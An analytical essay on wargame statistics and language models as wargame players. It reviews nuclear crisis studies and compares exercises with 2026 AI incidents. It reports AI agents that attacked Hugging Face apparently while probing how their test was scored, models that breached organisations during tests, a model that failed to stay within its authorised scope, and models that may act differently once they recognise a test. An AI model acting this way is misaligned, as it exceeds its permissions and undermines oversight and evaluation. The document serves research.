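For outcomes that a whole group decides or experiences together, such as whether the company calls the agency, the run is the right unit of analysis and the formula is unnecessary. A designer who wants individual opinions can collect them privately before the discussion starts, because after two hours of talking, ten similar answers may reflect one persuasive player's influence.

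Runs can overlap in the same way. If each of the three facilitators had led a third of the 43 games, a correlation of only 0.09 between games with the same facilitator would make them equivalent to 20 independent games.

### Comparing two versions

Many of the most useful questions are about differences, such as whether a legal duty to report makes companies call sooner. Suppose 30% of companies call at once without the duty and 60% do with it. A researcher usually wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard approximation for the number of runs in each version is

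(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For 30% and 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.09, or about 40 runs in each version and 80 altogether. With only 20 in each, the researcher would miss the difference about half the time.

| Rate without the duty | Rate with the duty | Runs needed in each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |
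| 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |

Testing whether the duty affects experts and students differently takes even more runs. The researcher is comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error, and so needs about four times as many runs in total to detect a gap of the same size.

Eighty runs with five players each would need 400 people. Reddie points out in the podcast by McBrien and colleagues that nobody will get a three-star general to play a hundred times. A designer has to give up some realism in the players, the scenario or the length of play to get enough runs.

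### Two experiments on nuclear weapons

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) made that trade-off in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They used their International Crisis Wargame to study how cyber weapons affect the decision to use nuclear ones. Teams of four to six act as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state, whose equally strong neighbour has seized part of its territory. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

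The researchers randomly assigned teams to four versions. Some teams had an *exploit*, a cyber weapon that could cut the neighbour off from its nuclear forces. Some had a *vulnerability*, meaning the neighbour could do the same to them. Others had both or neither. In each scenario, a team wrote one plan and chose from 16 actions. Teams faced no opponent and nobody adjudicated their moves, so a facilitator's rulings could not cause differences between runs.

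No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, the results were as follows:

| | With a vulnerability | Without a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **With an exploit** | 11% used nuclear weapons | 21% used nuclear weapons |
| **Without an exploit** | 0% | 0% |

Many scholars had feared the opposite, that a state whose nuclear forces were vulnerable would strike early, before it lost control of them.

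These percentages represent few teams. The list of sessions in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* shows that 20 of the roughly 115 teams played only the first scenario, which leaves about 95, or 24 in each version. Overall, 9% used nuclear weapons, which is eight or nine teams, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference and half the teams had one, the chance of that would be about 0.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the difference between 21% and 11% is about five teams against three, which could easily be luck. None of the roughly 48 teams without an exploit used nuclear weapons, which puts the upper bound on their rate at about 6%.

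Another finding is less secure. In the first scenario, about 40% of teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28% of teams without one. With roughly 58 teams on each side, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) gathered many more runs by putting their game, SIGNAL, online. The software applies the rules, so the game needs no facilitator. Three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for points by building towns, collecting resources and holding territory on an abstract map. The researchers recruited players through a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small paid tasks and other convenient channels.

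The experiment tested whether *tailored* nuclear weapons, which have a small blast or mainly disable electronics, make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games, the nuclear powers had only large weapons, which each destroy six spaces on the map. In another 216, they also had tailored weapons, such as one that destroys a single space. The published estimates imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games in each version.

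The tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, far too little to distinguish from chance. Reddie and Goldblum nevertheless write that nuclear use "appears more likely" with tailored weapons. The games don't show this, but they also don't show that tailored weapons make no difference. If the rate of nuclear use without them is 73%, the rate with them could be anywhere from 64% to 81% within the margin of error, so even 425 runs are too few to rule out a change of eight percentage points.

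Reddie and Goldblum also put similar scenarios to 208 people in a survey, where the tailored weapons had a large effect. About a third of those with only large weapons recommended using one, compared with nearly two-thirds of those with both kinds. The effect may have been large because respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and faced no retaliation. When the researchers counted only people who ranked a nuclear option first, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

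SIGNAL also shows how counting players instead of runs can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use first by game, with 425 observations, and then by nuclear-armed player, with 850. The estimated effect is identical, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.218 to 0.154. Entering every game twice would produce the same reduction. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit that adds up over observations, also doubles almost exactly. It therefore looks as if both players in each game received the same result, in which case the second analysis contains no new information. The conclusion doesn't change here, because the effect is negligible either way. With a larger effect, double counting could have made a doubtful result look firm.

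### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the condition under study, including characteristics nobody measured. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the condition caused the difference. In the International Crisis Wargame, the exploit made these players more willing to use nuclear weapons in this scenario.

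The reason it did so is less certain. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, but they randomly assigned exploits, not confidence, so their evidence for this explanation comes from the plans and surveys. That evidence is quite good, because players trusted the exploit more than the vulnerability even though the handouts described the two in almost the same words. Just over 30% of teams without an exploit even wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. But the handout described the exploit as having a high probability of success, and some teams may simply have believed it. A further experiment could vary the stated probability.

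The size of the effect may also be specific to the game. The researchers deliberately described a more powerful cyber weapon than a state is likely to have. A government might trust an actual cyber weapon less, and a real opponent would respond.

The overall rates in the two experiments are not estimates of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons appeared in 73% of games in SIGNAL, where two nuclear powers had up to five rounds to use them and players competed for points. They appeared in 9% of team plans in the International Crisis Wargame, where many players were senior professionals and each team made one plan for a country it was supposed to protect. A very high or low rate can also hide an effect that would appear in a more realistic game.

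*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The designers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival power had built AI into its national security system, and found no observable effect on strategy. Experienced players make the result more relevant to real crises. But as SIGNAL shows, researchers can miss an effect that exists, so the number of games matters as much as the players' experience.

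### Insight or experiment

Some wargame designers think this kind of counting misses what games are good for. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that a game's power comes from its effect on the players. Players live through a story and make its decisions themselves, so they absorb it more like a real experience than like a book. On this view, one intense game can be worth more to a future crisis manager than 80 short ones.

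Perla and McGrady's examples also show the danger. In 1998, President Clinton read a novel about a biological attack, and around the same time the White House held a wargame on the subject. He then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Neither the novel nor the game was evidence of how likely such an attack was, though the money may have been well spent. Perla and McGrady acknowledge that games can affect players for good or ill.

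Showing that games prepare people well also takes many cases. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with training the commanders who won the Pacific war, but note that a 2004 disaster game did not seem to help the Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to Hurricane Katrina. One success and one failure don't show how often games work. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign officials to play a game or read a briefing, then compare how they handle a new problem.

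Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that nobody understands war well enough to list everything that matters in it. Any game therefore leaves out something important, possibly without the designer knowing. He concludes that games cannot prove anything and can at best indicate possibilities and potential causes. Running the game more times doesn't solve this, because a factor missing from the design is missing from every run.

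Rubel is right about claims that extend beyond the game, but he does not reject all counting. He points out that some things in a game are real, such as the communication between staff officers who pass orders to each other in a simulated war. He accepts that researchers can collect valid statistics on this communication by running simple games many times. In the password exercise, a researcher could likewise count how disagreements about calling the agency end.

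Rubel also describes findings that need only one run. In a homeland security game, a state's emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless the agency formally requested it. Anyone could confirm this by reading the rules. More runs would have shown how many other states made the same mistake, but this agency already knew what it had to fix.

Those who call for experiments answer that people routinely draw conclusions that a single game cannot support. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, observe that wargames have often been one-offs built for exploration, sometimes without rigorous data collection. The War on the Rocks essay is harsher about games presented as analytic. Most of those it reviewed had too few control runs and did not properly account for error or statistical significance.

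According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), a 1983 US government wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be kept under control. One run was enough to show officials how control might be lost, but not how often that would happen or whether a particular policy would make it less likely. For questions of that kind, Rautenbach recommends experimental games that have simpler rules, vary one factor at a time, and are run dozens or hundreds of times.

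Open-ended games and experiments work best in that order. An open-ended game with experienced players can reveal that a company does not know whom to call. An experiment can then test whether a phone number on the wall changes what companies do. A designer who starts with the experiment may test something that makes no difference, because nobody has yet found out what the players are missing.

### Missing runs and flexible analysis

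Every calculation so far assumes that readers know about all the runs. Suppose people play 100 AI-box games and the gatekeeper releases the AI in ten. Players write up eight of the ten releases but only nine of the 90 refusals. Readers then see eight releases in 17 games, or 47%. The exact 95% interval is 23% to 72%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. If people played more games and reported them in the same way, the interval would narrow around a rate of about 47%.

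Exercises for governments and companies may go unreported for other reasons. Reddie considers sponsorship bias the most pernicious flaw in the field, because some games exist to approve a decision the sponsor has already made. In defence, the results are often classified and the designs proprietary. An outsider who reads about one alarming exercise can't tell whether the same organisation also ran nine uneventful ones.

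A researcher can also mislead readers about a complete set of runs by choosing which results to report. A game with 16 possible actions allows 16 comparisons between two groups. If the versions have no real effect and the actions are independent, there is still a 56% chance that at least one comparison will pass the usual 5% test (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Reddie and Goldblum, for instance, tested whether six characteristics of players were related to using nuclear weapons first, and found that women were less likely to do so. With six such tests, chance alone would produce at least one positive result about a quarter of the time, so the finding should be tested in a new set of games before anyone relies on it.

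Stopping early causes a similar problem. When there is no real effect, a researcher who plans 100 runs, tests the result after every 20 and stops as soon as it looks significant will still report an effect about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Registering the design in advance addresses most of this. Before the first run, the designer files a dated plan in a public registry. The plan includes the question, the versions, the number of runs, the main outcome and the rules for classifying doubtful cases. It should also include the rules for excluding runs. SIGNAL's analysis left out games that lasted fewer than three rounds or that a player abandoned. That is sensible, but if players tend to quit after a nuclear attack, the rule removes some of the games the study is about. Registering the rule beforehand at least lets readers know that the researchers did not choose it after seeing the results.

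Designers of open-ended games can't register surprising findings in advance, but they can register the question and the planned sessions. Afterward, they can report whatever happened and say which findings were unexpected, so that someone else can test those findings in new runs. A sponsor with secret material could still publish how many runs it held and how many of them it has described.

The AI-box protocol's advance announcements are a simple version of this. A public list of announced games, with a blank beside each unreported one, would let readers count the missing results.

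## Language models as players

A designer who can't find 400 people for 80 runs could use language models as players instead. According to the War on the Rocks essay on games between such models, they can complete hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for human players. The designer can also change one sentence of a role card and rerun the game with an identical model that has no memory of the earlier run. Models will write out their reasons at every step. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play nuclear crises against each other and collected about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Human games are also hard for outsiders to inspect, and CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wider access to AI tools would bring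 more citizens, academics and civil servants into foreign policy debates.

How useful language models are as players depends on the research question. A researcher may want to know how the models behave in a crisis, which matters if governments take advice from them or let them act. Or the researcher may use the models as stand-ins to learn what people would do. If a model plays the chief executive in the password exercise and keeps quiet for six hours, the designer has learned something about that model, but someone still has to find out whether human chief executives do the same.

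A language model is in one way better qualified than any human to play the AI agent, because it is an AI itself. But it would still be following a role card, and it may differ greatly from the more capable system the designer wants to study.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games played only by models provide data about models, not about the human judgement that wargames exist to study. The other War on the Rocks essay agrees that such games reveal much more about models than about how people would fight a war, but it still favours calling them wargames because people and AI systems may make future decisions together.

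### Eight nations run by the same model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) raised the concern that models might make conflicts worse in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional nations for 14 one-day turns. Each turn, they could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 runs.

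The researchers scored each action for escalation: −2 for a conciliatory action, 4 for military posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model had a positive average score after the first turn, even in the neutral situation, where nobody had attacked anyone. On this scale, though, one act of posturing cancels two conciliatory ones, so a positive score doesn't mean that hostile actions outnumbered friendly ones. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model in every situation, but most of these increases were not statistically significant.

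The differences between models were much clearer. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them about once per run on average. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched about 20 nuclear strikes per run. With differences this large under the same rules, "language models escalate" is a poor summary of the results.

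Even in the neutral situation, each nation had a written history and goals that could conflict with those of others, since some wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study how the models behave without conflicting goals. They say people tend to act more cautiously in similar games, but this game had no human players.

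### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Payne used newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

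They chose from a menu of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a value, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Part of the menu | Options | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing down | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Returning to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Limited sanctions, or a full-scale assault |
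| Nuclear signals, threats and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Move nuclear weapons forward (175), or strike one military target (450) |
| Nuclear campaign and threats against cities | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes (725), or a demand for surrender (850) |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that backed down therefore lost territory unless its opponent backed down at least as far. The two threats against cities, valued at 850 and 950, counted as 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players another reason to use one.

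No model chose any of the eight ways of backing down. The most accommodating option they chose was to return to the start, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that concern for their reputation may have deterred them. A simpler explanation is that the scoring made restrained players lose territory. The models did not see the scoring values, but they could have learned this by following the territorial balance from turn to turn.

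### What the 95% counts

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, meaning that in 20 of the 21 games at least one side took an action with a value of 450 or more. Two of the actions in that range are threats against cities, in which nobody fires anything. Three times, a side threatened the other's cities but the threat had less weight because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon.

The count also seems to include accidents. Each action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the menu, and 86% of games had at least one accident. A three-step accident could turn a decision to move weapons forward into a nuclear strike. For example, Payne's table of nuclear use by model lists GPT-5.2 as reaching strategic nuclear war twice, but it had chosen 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to that level. The 95% is therefore an upper limit on the share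 of games in which a model chose to use a nuclear weapon.

The figure is lower for each side taken separately. Claude reached 450 or more in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Single decisions reached that level far less often. Leaving out final turns, Payne counts 28 such choices, less than 5% of the total. If each choice independently had a 4.5% chance of being that extreme, a game of average length, with about 31 choices, would still have a 76% chance of including one. Longer games would raise that chance even if the models were no more aggressive.

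Both sides used nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95% of games, the same figure as above by coincidence. Panda and Reddie quote 95% as the share in which at least one side did so, but Payne reports that this happened in every game.

The models still turned to nuclear weapons often, and GPT-5.2 did so most readily in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won six. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure, but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The instructions in some of those scenarios practically ordered a nuclear attack. In one, both leaders were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear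 weapons in a race for mineral deposits, where the only pressure came from the deadline and a winner-takes-all rule. It held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. Time pressure therefore probably mattered, and playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would show how much.

The models' written reasons need similar care, because they can reflect the role a model was given. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, and Payne compares it to President Nixon, who wanted opponents to think he was a madman. But the role card for one of the two leaders called him unpredictable and described his style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated those words, so it was at least partly playing its assigned character. Payne answers this kind of objection by pointing out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style,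 which is good evidence that the cards did not determine everything.

### The goal or the training data

The War on the Rocks essay describes three versions of a game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, face a crisis over a long-disputed border. The team expected escalation because of Payne's results and those of Rivera and colleagues. In the first version, the models set their own aims, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The team then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit aim of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

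The team attributes escalation to the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition, but admits that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Its design also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the models had no set goals at first, and they could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. The team does not know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie blame the training data. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war early or live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials keep their doubts private. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

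Neither explanation is enough on its own. In one of Payne's scenarios, where allies were watching for weakness, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signals. The aims were the same, so the models' dispositions must have mattered. But GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game and behaved very differently from one scenario to another, so the game mattered too. In another game, Claude justified threatening the other side's cities by citing its role as the aggressor and the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not return.

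A model's disposition also depends on how companies adjust it after the first stage of training, using people's ratings of its answers. Payne suggests that this adjustment made GPT-5.2 restrained, but that the restraint can give way when defeat approaches. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis in almost the opposite way, as an explanation of why models escalate. The results for GPT-4-Base fit Payne's version, since it had not been adjusted this way and was by far the most violent model, although it was also worse at following instructions.

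*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 recent works on AI in wargames and sorts the games by how much creative freedom the players and adjudicators have. It recommends deciding when and how to use language models according to the application, and focuses mostly on games that leave both groups free. Payne's game was near the opposite end, because players chose from a menu and formulas decided the outcomes. The menu had 21 steps above the starting point and eight below, which may itself suggest that escalation is normal.

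A researcher could separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the menu by running four versions of the border crisis, with or without an explicit goal and with either a menu of moves or a free choice. Running each version 100 times would be infeasible with people, but models could do it quickly. The researcher would need to use several different models, because a result from one might not hold for the others.

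### The same game with experts and models

Unlike these studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. It used 214 national security experts in 48 teams and three OpenAI models, each of which simulated 80 games. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, they proposed a response after the weapon had killed Chinese fishermen by mistake. The two moves offered 21 actions in total.

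The researchers asked the models to imitate human players as accurately as possible, and a single model wrote the discussion for a team of six. The study therefore tested whether models can predict people, whereas Payne studied how models themselves play.

| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by the experts, out of 21 | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
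| Teams that were aggressive in move two after being aggressive in move one | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Teams that were aggressive in move two after showing restraint in move one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |
| Did the crew's training with the weapon affect decisions? | No | Yes | No | No |

The first row is weaker evidence that models act like experts than it looks, because an action counts as a match if the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. With only 48 human teams, quite large differences could go unnoticed. The more advanced models also matched the experts on fewer actions, so a designer can't assume that a better model imitates people better.

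This study's results were mixed, though Payne summarises it as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets, with a human deciding whether to shoot. Responses in the second move showed no clear pattern.

Adding the president's priorities to the briefing had unexpected effects. The priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. They made GPT-3.5 about 17 percentage points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon. A designer can't tell how a model will weigh the goals on a role card just by reading the card.

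The simulated discussions were the weakest part. Each character made a short statement, agreed with the others and rarely returned to the subject, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Changing the players' backgrounds made no measurable difference, and neither did describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. With these models, writing different biographies might not produce different teams, so the simulations would be useless for studying how a cautious head of security restrains a reckless chief executive.

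These models were from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers expected later ones to produce better discussions, as GPT-4 already had. Payne's tournament doesn't show whether they do, because no people played his game. Researchers could test this directly by giving current models the same briefing and comparing them with the 48 expert teams again. They would also have to check that the models were not recalling those teams' results, which have since been published.

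### Ten thousand runs of the wrong player

Suppose 30% of real companies would call the agency at once in the password exercise, but a language model does so in 50% of runs. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 cuts the margin of error from about ten percentage points to one, but the model's rate is still 20 points too high for companies. Six runs with real executives would, on average, come closer to the companies' rate than any number of runs with the model, because chance would put them off by about 19 points.

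Using several models helps if they are wrong in different directions, but they may share the same errors because they are trained on much of the same text. All three models in the study by Lamparth and colleagues were too inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, so averaging their responses would not have removed the error.

The better remedy is to measure how models' play differs from people's, as both Payne and the War on the Rocks team call for. Models would play games for which human results already exist, and researchers would record the differences. If models came close to the human results in many different games, researchers would have some reason to trust them in a new one. But the correction needed for a confrontation at sea may be wrong for a stolen password, and nobody has human results for a crisis involving superintelligence, where models would be most useful as stand-ins for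 human players.

Repeating games is much more useful when the models themselves are the subject of study. Payne's result of 20 games out of 21 has an exact 95% confidence interval of 76% to almost 100%, and another thousand games would narrow it considerably. The result would still apply only to the models, scenarios and scoring he used. Newer versions have since replaced his three models, as he expected they soon would.

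### When a model recognises the game

A person who plays a president knows that nobody will die. A language model may also work out that it is in a test, and that could change what it does. It might launch a nuclear strike because the war is obviously fictional, and so seem more dangerous than it is. Or it might hold back because it has learned that evaluators look for aggression, in which case the game would understate the danger.

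The three studies differed in how real they made the scenario seem to the models. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Payne's models led countries called State Alpha and State Beta, which are hard to mistake for real ones. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that they were simulating a wargame. When they stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the people being simulated were only playing at being military leaders, the main results did not change. This is mildly reassuring for those two models, but imitating players is different from making a decision that the model treats as real.

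Repeating the scenario doesn't help, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it every time. A researcher could present the same decision in several forms, from an obvious game to a realistic set of cables and intelligence reports, and compare the choices. If the choices differ, recognition is a likely cause. If they don't, either recognition makes no difference or the model recognised every version. Asking the model whether it suspected a test may help, but models don't always report their reasoning accurately.

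### People and models at the same table

Researchers can also keep people in the decision-making roles and have models play the other characters. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games of this kind, the first held in April 2025. People played alongside or against characters simulated by Snow Globe, a system for open-ended wargames built by the technology investor IQT. The organisers used the games to study how intelligence officers and AI might work together.

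Panda and Reddie favour supporting roles of this sort. They suggest that models could draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, help a red team think through an opponent's options and look for patterns in the notes afterwards. In the password exercise, a model could play dozens of bank customers phoning with different complaints, while former officials decide what to do. The facilitator should keep a record of everything the model told the players, because a single invented detail, such as a customer's claim that a second bank has failed, could be the reason they ordered a shutdown.

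## How the exercises compare with real AI systems and events

For most AI exercises, whether played by people or language models, nobody could check the results against real events, because the AI systems in them did not exist. That began to change in 2026, when AI agents attacked a real company, OpenAI postponed a release over safety, and researchers tested real AI systems against professional persuaders.

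### What a fair check needs

A finding has to be specific enough that real events could prove it wrong. "Officials will struggle in an AI crisis" is too vague, because some official struggles in every crisis. "The government will need more than a week to learn who is responsible" is testable, because in a real crisis the government might find out sooner.

A finding also counts as a forecast only if it was recorded before the event. Otherwise an analyst can search the notes afterwards for a remark that turned out to be right. RAND finished the 26 games in its loss-of-control synthesis in February 2026, so the incidents of that summer cannot have influenced the players. But the analysts chose what to report after the games, so anyone treating their list as a forecast needs to know when they settled it.

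Finally, the event has to resemble the scenario in whatever respect produced the finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in about a third of the more recent Intelligence Rising games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories by force. This finding is specific and has been on record since 2024. No such invasion has happened, but a game covers many years, so it is too early to count the finding as a wrong prediction.

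Even a finding that passes all these tests may be less impressive than it looks, because people might have expected the same thing without an exercise, or the exercise might have changed the event. Both problems arise with a pandemic exercise that the US government held a few months before COVID-19.

### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion over several months. According to HuffPost, officials from more than a dozen federal agencies, several states and hospitals responded to a new influenza that began in China and travelled with international tourists. In the scenario, it became a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and by then 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

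The record is unusually well timed because HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, before anyone had identified COVID-19. The key findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), dated January, begin with legal powers, funding and planning.

Journalists were struck by how closely the scenario resembled the real outbreak. But HHS's writers, not the players, chose China and the tourists, so the similarity shows that the writers picked a plausible threat. The players' actions are a better test. Dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part, and Government Technology reported in 2020 that many of them were now leading the state's response to the real virus, an overlap that few AI exercises can match. It also relayed a New York Times report that the draft described widespread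 confusion within the federal government.

Officials had been trying for years to fix many of the problems in the US response to COVID-19. Think Global Health presents the Crimson Contagion exercise as a damning verdict on twenty years of preparation, but it also lists earlier warnings. Witnesses told Congress in the summer of 2018 that the country remained unprepared, the government's own 2019 health security strategy identified unmet needs, and an international index found preparedness inadequate around the world that year. Someone who had never heard of Crimson Contagion could therefore have predicted that the United States would cope badly. The exercise deserves credit only for what it added to these warnings, such as showing who was confused about what.

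The exercise may also have changed what happened. HuffPost, again citing the New York Times, says the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. But two people who worked on New Mexico's response explained on a podcast by CNA, a research organisation, how the exercise had shaped it. If officials fix a problem that an exercise reveals, the problem may not recur, which would make a correct finding look wrong. An evaluator should therefore look first at places where nobody acted on the findings.

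### Who did it, and who was told

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, held in spring 2025, players kept asking who had launched the attack. The scenario withheld the answer in the first turn, so their questions are only weak evidence that attribution would be a problem in a real attack. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of whether it is, and of how long attribution takes.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing, and moved to contain them. This was a week after the attack ended. RAND's exercise had also put a week between the attack and the news that AI agents were responsible.

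The players had wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner. In July, the owner provided that information. This fits another concern in RAND's report, that the government would have to rely on the owners or operators of affected networks for information about an AI's behaviour. Some players also suggested partnering with AI companies, because they might have more expertise and better tools than the government. In a case like this, a partnership would help only if the company looked for its own agents and reported what it found.

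Players also wanted to know whether such an attack was accidental or intentional, a question that took longer to answer in the real case. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified the agents. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Neither "accidental" nor "intentional" fits this well, because the agents were pursuing an aim but apparently no person had ordered the attack.

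An incident at an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, involved a different kind of delay. The portal was accessed on 18 June, but the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, officials could not ask who was responsible. The dates don't show whether anyone else knew earlier, so the delay could have happened because someone withheld the information or because nobody had noticed the access. Anthropic's disclosure also came late. The company said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

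The Robot Insurgency could not have revealed this kind of delay, because its players start as members of a government that already knows about the attack and the 26 deaths. In the invented password exercise, the company kept the agency uninformed for six hours, which now looks too short. To study such delays, a designer would have to start the exercise earlier, with players who have noticed something odd and must decide whom to tell.

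The July attack supports the players' view that attribution is slow and important, but the Medicare case suggests that it may not be the slowest step. RAND's more interesting finding was that the right response to China would be the wrong response to a rogue AI. That remains untested, because a break-in at one company did not force Washington to choose between mobilising against China and asking it for help.

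### A company that did wait

In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 seem to contradict this, including pauses in August and September and a shelved release. OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported the September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the shelved release.

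| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Closest choice in the game |
|---|---|---|
| August | Paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th | Pausing research |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its cyber abilities | Deploying |
| By 25 September | Paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they work with tools | Pausing research |
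| Reported 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Delaying deployment |

The training pauses concern a different decision. Teams in the game also sometimes stopped development before the last step. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this often prevented a catastrophe, but they called such caution "perhaps less realistic". The real pauses suggest that it is more realistic than they expected, at least for short pauses. The game could hardly have represented a short pause, because each turn lasts two years and a two-week pause is only about 2% of a turn.

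OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is much closer to the choice the teams faced. The company had planned to release the model but held it back after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This shows that an AI company will sometimes wait. The games did not justify concluding otherwise, since even 43 games without a delay can't rule out an occasional one.

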